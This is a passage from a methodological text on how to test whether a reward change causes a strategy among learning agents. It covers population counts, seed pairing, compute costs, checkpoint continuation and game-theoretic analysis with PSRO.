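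The model could manage without investigating only because the hazard was so predictable. A designer who saw only that investigation had stopped might instead blame the score, which penalizes each investigation. Varying the hazard's position during training would test the score more fairly than removing the penalty.

Malenfant's experiments also show that the effect of an incentive can depend on the partners. With scripted partners, raising the cost of investigating made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5, which investigated almost every time. When the partners were models making their own choices, its rate fell from 55.6% when investigating was free to 0% when it cost 0.40. The settings also differed in another way, because investigating was guaranteed to save the team only with scripted partners. Even so, anyone who claims that the cost stops this model from investigating has to specify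 the setting.

### Reading the three designs together

The table below assumes that the strategy appears reliably in the baseline runs and that the experimenter has repeated each test often enough to rule out chance. "Removed" means agents show the strategy with the original reward but not with the new one, and "persists" means they show it with both. The fixed-population results come from training new agents among the fixed population. No pattern of results shows by itself that a reward was wrong, because that also depends on what the designer wanted.

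| Frozen partners | Every agent retrained | Fixed populations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | Removed in all | The change removes the strategy without any help from the partners' adaptation. The original reward produced it with every partner tested, though untested partners may differ. |
| Removed | Removed | Removed in some, absent with both rewards in others | The change works in this group. The strategy needs both the original reward and certain kinds of partner. |
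| Removed | Persists | Removed in some | The original reward supports the strategy among the existing partners, but their adaptation restores it or a backup cause takes over. |
| Persists | Removed | Persists in all | The change works through the partners' adaptation, or by making the group more likely to reach a different stable outcome. |
| Persists | Persists | Persists in all | This change is not enough. The reward may still be one of several sufficient causes, so the next test is to change other rewards along with it. |
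| Persists | Persists | Absent with both rewards once the partners are more varied | The original reward does not produce the strategy by itself, and narrow training is a likely cause. |

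## How many populations must be retrained, and what can stand in for them?

Agents with identical rewards can learn different things in different training runs, so an experimenter has to repeat a test before attributing a difference to the new reward. A population here means a group of agents that learned together from one random start. The strength of the evidence from repeated tests depends mainly on the number of independently trained populations, and far less on the number of agents or test episodes.

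### What counts as one repetition

Agents in the same population influence one another's learning, so their results are not separate pieces of evidence. Test episodes are no substitute either, because every episode from a population uses the same finished policies. If an experimenter trains $n$ populations and runs $m$ test episodes with each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm},$$

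where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between populations and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between episodes within a population. Extra episodes shrink only the second term. A million episodes from one population show very precisely how that population behaves and almost nothing about what the next one would learn.

Researchers sometimes count each agent, rather than each run, as a sample. *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) ran each two-agent test 50 times and treated the results as 100 samples. If the two results from a run have a correlation of 0.5, those 100 samples give as much information about the average as about 67 independent ones, and if the correlation is 1, only as much as 50.

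Larger populations don't solve the problem. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 simulated footballers together, drawing four at random for each two-a-side match, but all 32 still make up one population. The training method would also spoil a test of one agent's reward, because agents that lost too often copied the networks and some settings of stronger ones, including the weights on different parts of the reward. A reward given to one agent could therefore spread through the population or disappear from it.

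Repeated tests against one frozen population are easily mistaken for tests across many populations, because the experimenter trains a new agent each time. Suppose the effect of a reward change varies between baseline populations with a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance in retraining adds noise with the same standard deviation to each measurement. An experimenter who repeats the test 16 times against one frozen population will get results with a standard deviation of about 10 points and report a standard error of $10/\sqrt{16}=2.5$. But all 16 tests used the same sample of partners, so her average has a standard error of 10.3 as an estimate of the effect across populations. One test against each of 16 populations would reduce that to 3.5.

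### How many populations are enough

To compare two arms (sets of populations trained under different conditions), the approximate number of populations needed in each is

$$n\approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}=15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance between populations with the same rewards, and $\Delta$ is the difference the experimenter wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the reward has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\Delta$ if it exists. A difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 populations per arm, and half a standard deviation takes about 63. (An exact calculation for the usual $t$-test gives 17 and 64.)

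The formula also gives the smallest difference an experimenter can reliably detect, which is about 1.4 standard deviations with eight populations per arm and about 2.3 with three. Piche and colleagues trained their cooperative language models in eight runs, and Mao and Perrault checked how their two cooks divided the work in only one run.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a tutorial on such calculations for reinforcement learning. They warn that a test's error rates can be wrong when the data violate its assumptions. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed.

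*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows how comparing groups of only five training runs can mislead. The researchers trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings except for the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. They split the ten runs into two groups of five, and a standard test found a significant difference between the groups ($p=0.0016$). There are 126 ways to make such a split, so this one result doesn't show how often seeds alone produce a significant difference, but it does show that the difference can be large.

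In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperating agents published from 2016 to 2022. Most used few training runs, which the reviewers attribute to the cost of computing, and a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

When populations settle into one of several stable outcomes, the experimenter can count how many reach each. The equivalent formula for proportions is

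$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

To detect a rise in joint hunting from 50% to 80% of runs, she needs about 36 populations per arm.

### Using the same random seeds in both arms

An experimenter can sometimes manage with fewer populations by pairing them. She trains one population with the old reward and one with the new reward from the same random seed, then analyses the difference within each pair. If $\rho$ is the correlation between paired outcomes, and both arms vary equally, the number of pairs needed is about

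$$n\approx 15.7\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 halves the requirement.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns its tax policy. The intervention let the government also pay a universal basic income. With 22 seeds and a government rewarded for both output and equality, wealth inequality fell by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis paired the 44 runs by seed. When it ignored the pairing, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, so the result was inconclusive.

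The correlations were high, from 0.68 to 0.99 across the outcomes and government objectives reported. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the government settled into, and that adding the basic income only adjusted policy within that regime. This evidence comes from one simulator and a fairly gentle intervention. A reward change that moves populations from one stable outcome to another would probably weaken the correlation. Pairing would then do little to reduce noise in the estimated difference, and a negative correlation would increase it. Matching seeds takes no extra computation, though, so the experimenter can do it routinely and check the correlation afterwards.

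### What the three designs cost

Take a game with five agents, 16 populations per arm, and a cost of one unit for each agent trained.

| Experiment | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline populations | 16 × 5 | 80 |
| One agent's reward changed, partners frozen | 16 × 1 | 16 |
| Control copies for the frozen test | 16 × 1 | 16 |
| One agent's reward changed, everyone retrained | 16 × 5 | 80 |
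| Each agent's reward changed in turn, everyone retrained | 5 × 16 × 5 | 400 |
| All 32 combinations of old and new rewards, baseline included | 32 × 16 × 5 | 2,560 |

Once the baseline populations are available, the frozen test requires 32 units, including its control copies. The co-retrained test requires 80 units and can use the baseline populations for comparison.

The unit count leaves out the compute needed to run frozen partners, which still have to observe and act in every training episode. Suppose half of each unit goes to running an agent and half to its learning. One learner with four frozen partners then uses 3 units instead of 1, so the frozen test with its control uses 96 units, more than retraining everyone. The count also omits failed runs, storage and the work of tuning the learning algorithm. An experimenter should therefore time one run of each kind before assuming that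 freezing saves compute.

The 2,560 units cover 16 populations for every combination of rewards, which is more than some questions require. A single population per combination needs only 160 units. Each agent then has its new reward in 16 of the 32 populations and its old reward in the other 16, so the same set of runs provides a 16-against-16 comparison for the average effect of each agent's new reward. But that average includes populations in which the other agents' rewards have also changed, so it can't replace a direct test of what agent 1's new reward does while its partners keep their original rewards.

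### What large training runs have cost

The best-documented compute requirements are from 2019 and are now outdated, but they show how quickly repeated training becomes impractical. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to build forts, seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Reaching that point took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, over 34 hours. The published learning curves average three runs, and sixteen runs of that length in succession would take almost 23 days.

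OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, came from a single training run. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. A later run from scratch, called Rerun, used about 150. An experimental arm of 16 runs that size would take 2,400, about three times as much as the original project. The football teams that Liu and colleagues used as test opponents each had 25 billion frames of experience.

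These figures understate how much training a reward intervention would require. One network controlled all five of OpenAI Five's heroes, and the hide-and-seek agents also shared their parameters. To change one agent's reward without directly retraining the others, the experimenter would have to give that agent a separate network. When Baker and colleagues gave each hide-and-seek agent its own network, the same strategies emerged but took more experience to learn.

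Training several language models together raises the same problem with much larger networks, which may be why studies such as those by Piche and colleagues report so few runs.

### Continuing from a checkpoint

The experimenter can load a trained baseline population, change agent 1's reward and let all the agents continue learning, instead of training a new population from scratch. If this takes a tenth as long as the original training, an arm of 16 five-agent populations requires 8 units of training instead of 80.

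Over ten months, Berner and colleagues changed OpenAI Five's network, observations and rewards, and new versions of the game came out. Training from scratch after each change would have been too expensive, so they developed a procedure called surgery, which they used more than twenty times. In the simplest case, surgery builds a new network that chooses actions with exactly the same probabilities as the old one, and training resumes from there.

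Rerun was trained from scratch with the final version of the setup and eventually won over 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because OpenAI Five had also spent months training under earlier versions of the setup. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a continued run ends where a fresh one would.

A continued run can miss a real effect of the new reward, as it would with the settled foragers in the Stag Hunt. It can also suggest an effect that isn't there. Around 380 million episodes into training, the hide-and-seek seekers learned to ride on top of a box to reach the hiders. A designer who changed a reward shortly before then and continued training might credit the change with a strategy that would have emerged anyway. To guard against this, she can continue a second copy of each population with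 its old reward for just as long. She also has to start from many separate baseline populations, because 16 continuations of one population share its history.

### Retraining only some partners

Letting one or two partners learn and freezing the rest is often a poor compromise, because the comparison needs control runs in which the same agents retrain with the old reward. If $k$ agents learn in each run, including agent 1, the new-reward and control runs together take $2\times16\times k$ units. That is 32 units with all partners frozen, 64 with one partner learning and 96 with two. Retraining all five agents and comparing them with the existing baseline takes 80.

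In general, partial retraining takes less compute than full retraining only when fewer than half the agents learn. It could save a lot of compute in a population of fifty if the frozen agents take little to run. But the experimenter has to guess which partners matter, and she may unfreeze too few to see the effect. Partial retraining is more useful for tracing an effect that full retraining has already shown.

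### Smaller and faster environments

A simpler game, a smaller network or a shorter run can greatly reduce the computation needed to train each population, but the strategy under study may not appear. Baker and colleagues found that hide-and-seek agents went through fewer stages when the environment varied less between episodes, and sometimes learned simpler strategies instead. Halving the standard batch of 64,000 samples per learning step made little difference to how many episodes the agents needed, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. Stopping early can also miss later strategies, since box riding took almost three times as many episodes to appear as ramp defence.

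Another way to save time is to rewrite the environment so that a graphics processor can run thousands of copies at once. Even if the rules stay the same, the rewrite may change details that affect learning. Gorsane and colleagues compared published results for one popular algorithm on a single map of the StarCraft benchmark. Scores differed even between papers that matched in game version, training time and every other detail they reported. Before moving to a faster version, an experimenter should check that baseline populations learn the same strategies in it about as often as in the original.

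The choice of test games can also change a conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of four algorithms on 14 StarCraft maps. Across all 14 maps, one algorithm was clearly the best, but its performance advantage over the runner-up vanished when they kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty. To avoid this, the designer can choose the low-compute environments before she sees how the new reward performs in any of them.

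### Calculating the answer from stored results

Empirical game-theoretic analysis replaces some retraining with a table of simulated results. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys the method, which Cheng used to study banking rules. The analyst chooses a few finished policies for each agent and simulates each possible combination, called a profile, many times. The average payoffs form a small game, and standard algorithms can find its equilibria.

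The method suits reward interventions because the analyst can reuse old simulations. If the logs record how many apples each agent picked and how many shots it fired, she can calculate what agent 1 would have earned under a penalty of 0.1, 0.5 or 2 per shot, then solve the game again for each penalty without more training. Wellman and colleagues describe a 2006 study with a similar aim, set in a trading competition where software agents were buying far more supplies than they needed. The researchers solved a separate game model for each of several storage charges. Higher charges reduced the buying, but no reasonable charge solved the problem.

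The table grows quickly. Five agents with three policies each have $3^5=243$ profiles. If all five agents are interchangeable, only 21 profiles are distinct. If an intervention changes agent 1's reward and only the other four remain interchangeable, 45 are distinct. Policies from different runs may also work badly together, as the pricing programs did, which would distort the table.

#### What the error guarantees cover

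Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove a result about noise in the payoff table. Suppose every payoff in the table is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. At a true equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching policy, but the table can show a gain of up to $2\varepsilon$ if the new policy's payoff is $\varepsilon$ too high and the old one's is $\varepsilon$ too low. An analyst who keeps every profile with apparent gains of up to $2\varepsilon$ will therefore miss no true equilibrium. Errors can also hide up to $2\varepsilon$ of real gain, so no profile she keeps can offer a real gain of more than $4\varepsilon$.

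The survey by Wellman and colleagues gives a sufficient number of simulations per profile:

$$m\ge\frac{c^2\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $c$ is the range of the payoffs, $K$ the number of payoffs to estimate and $\delta$ the accepted chance that any of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Imagine a noisy version of the fishery with payoffs that span 5 points. It has two policies per agent, so four profiles and eight payoffs. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 7,200 rounds per profile. That is cheap when simulation is fast, but one supply-chain game in the survey took seven hours of processor time for a single sample.

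Such bounds are often very conservative. In one of the survey's auction examples, the bound for 20 samples per profile guaranteed only that estimated payoffs were within about 5.6 points of their true values. Yet in the true game, a player could gain at most 0.01 by deviating from the equilibrium calculated from those samples.

The guarantee has a more serious limit when the designer wants to know about behaviour, because it covers only payoffs. In the fishery with the fining bonus, the exact equilibrium is 20% fining and 50% overharvesting. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the analyst may keep profiles in which an agent could gain up to 0.4 by switching. No fining with 65% overharvesting qualifies, since agent 1 could gain 0.3 and agent 2 could gain 0.35, and so does 50% fining with 25% overharvesting. A payoff table accurate to within 0.1 can therefore leave the effect on fining anywhere from zero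 to at least 50 percentage points.

#### Strategies missing from the table

The guarantee also covers only the policies in the table. A baseline run of the fishery ends with agent 1 never fining and agent 2 always overharvesting. If the analyst includes only these two policies, the table has no policy that fines, so the new reward appears to change nothing.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, a method that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, fills such gaps by training new policies and adding them to the table. In the version that trains against the current equilibrium, it would go through the fishery like this:

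1. The table starts with "never fine" and "always overharvest". With the new reward, agent 1 trains against constant overharvesting and learns to fine every time.
2. The new policy goes into the table, where the equilibrium is now constant fining and constant overharvesting. Agent 2 trains against constant fining and learns restraint.
3. The table now has two policies for each agent. Its equilibrium is 20% fining and 50% overharvesting, and no further training can improve on it for either agent.

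Two trained policies were enough to find the equilibrium that simple learners would cycle around without reaching. A frozen-partner test produces the first of these policies, so an experimenter who has run that test already has it.

Larger games rarely go so smoothly. Wellman and colleagues give a four-strategy example in which each of the first few additions makes the calculated solution worse, and only the last one fixes it. Results also depend on how the analyst picks opponents for the next round of training. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, got better game models when they picked opponents using a stricter kind of equilibrium that also requires sensible play in situations the players don't expect to reach. Their algorithm handles two players.

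PSRO doesn't necessarily take less compute than retraining either. With five agents, a round that trains one new policy for each uses five units of compute, as much as retraining a whole population. PSRO saves compute when the designer wants to compare many possible rewards and can reuse the stored policies. Even then, an actual training run might not reach the equilibrium PSRO finds.

### Where to spend a limited budget

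For the five-agent example, a reasonable order is:

1. Train five baseline populations, for 25 units. If the strategy appears in only one of them, the designer learns early that she is studying a matter of chance as much as of reward. The five also give a first estimate of the variance, though a poor one, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. She should add baselines until the estimate steadies, then fix the number per arm before training anything with the new reward. If she instead checks after every run and stops at the first significant result, her false-alarm rate will be well above 5%.
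2. Recalculate the logged results under several candidate rewards. This needs no training and can show that a penalty is too small to change which existing policy pays best. It can't rule a reward out, because the logs lack any strategy that only the new reward would teach.
3. Run the frozen test with its control, for 32 units plus the cost of running the partners. It shows whether the new reward removes the strategy without the partners' adaptation, but it can't replace step 4. A designer who only wants to know whether the change works in a group that keeps learning can skip this step.
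4. Retrain every agent with the one changed reward, for 80 units. None of the substitutes measures the total effect reliably. With 16 baselines, the spending so far comes to 192 units.
5. Choose the next test according to any disagreement between steps 3 and 4. If the strategy survived among frozen partners but vanished when everyone retrained, continuing the baseline populations with the new reward will show whether the old behaviour is still stable. If it vanished among frozen partners but survived full retraining, releasing the partners a few at a time can show whose adaptation restores it.
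6. Change the other agents' rewards last, starting with one population per combination. This costs up to 160 units, and it is worth paying only if the earlier results suggest that agent 1's reward shares responsibility with another.
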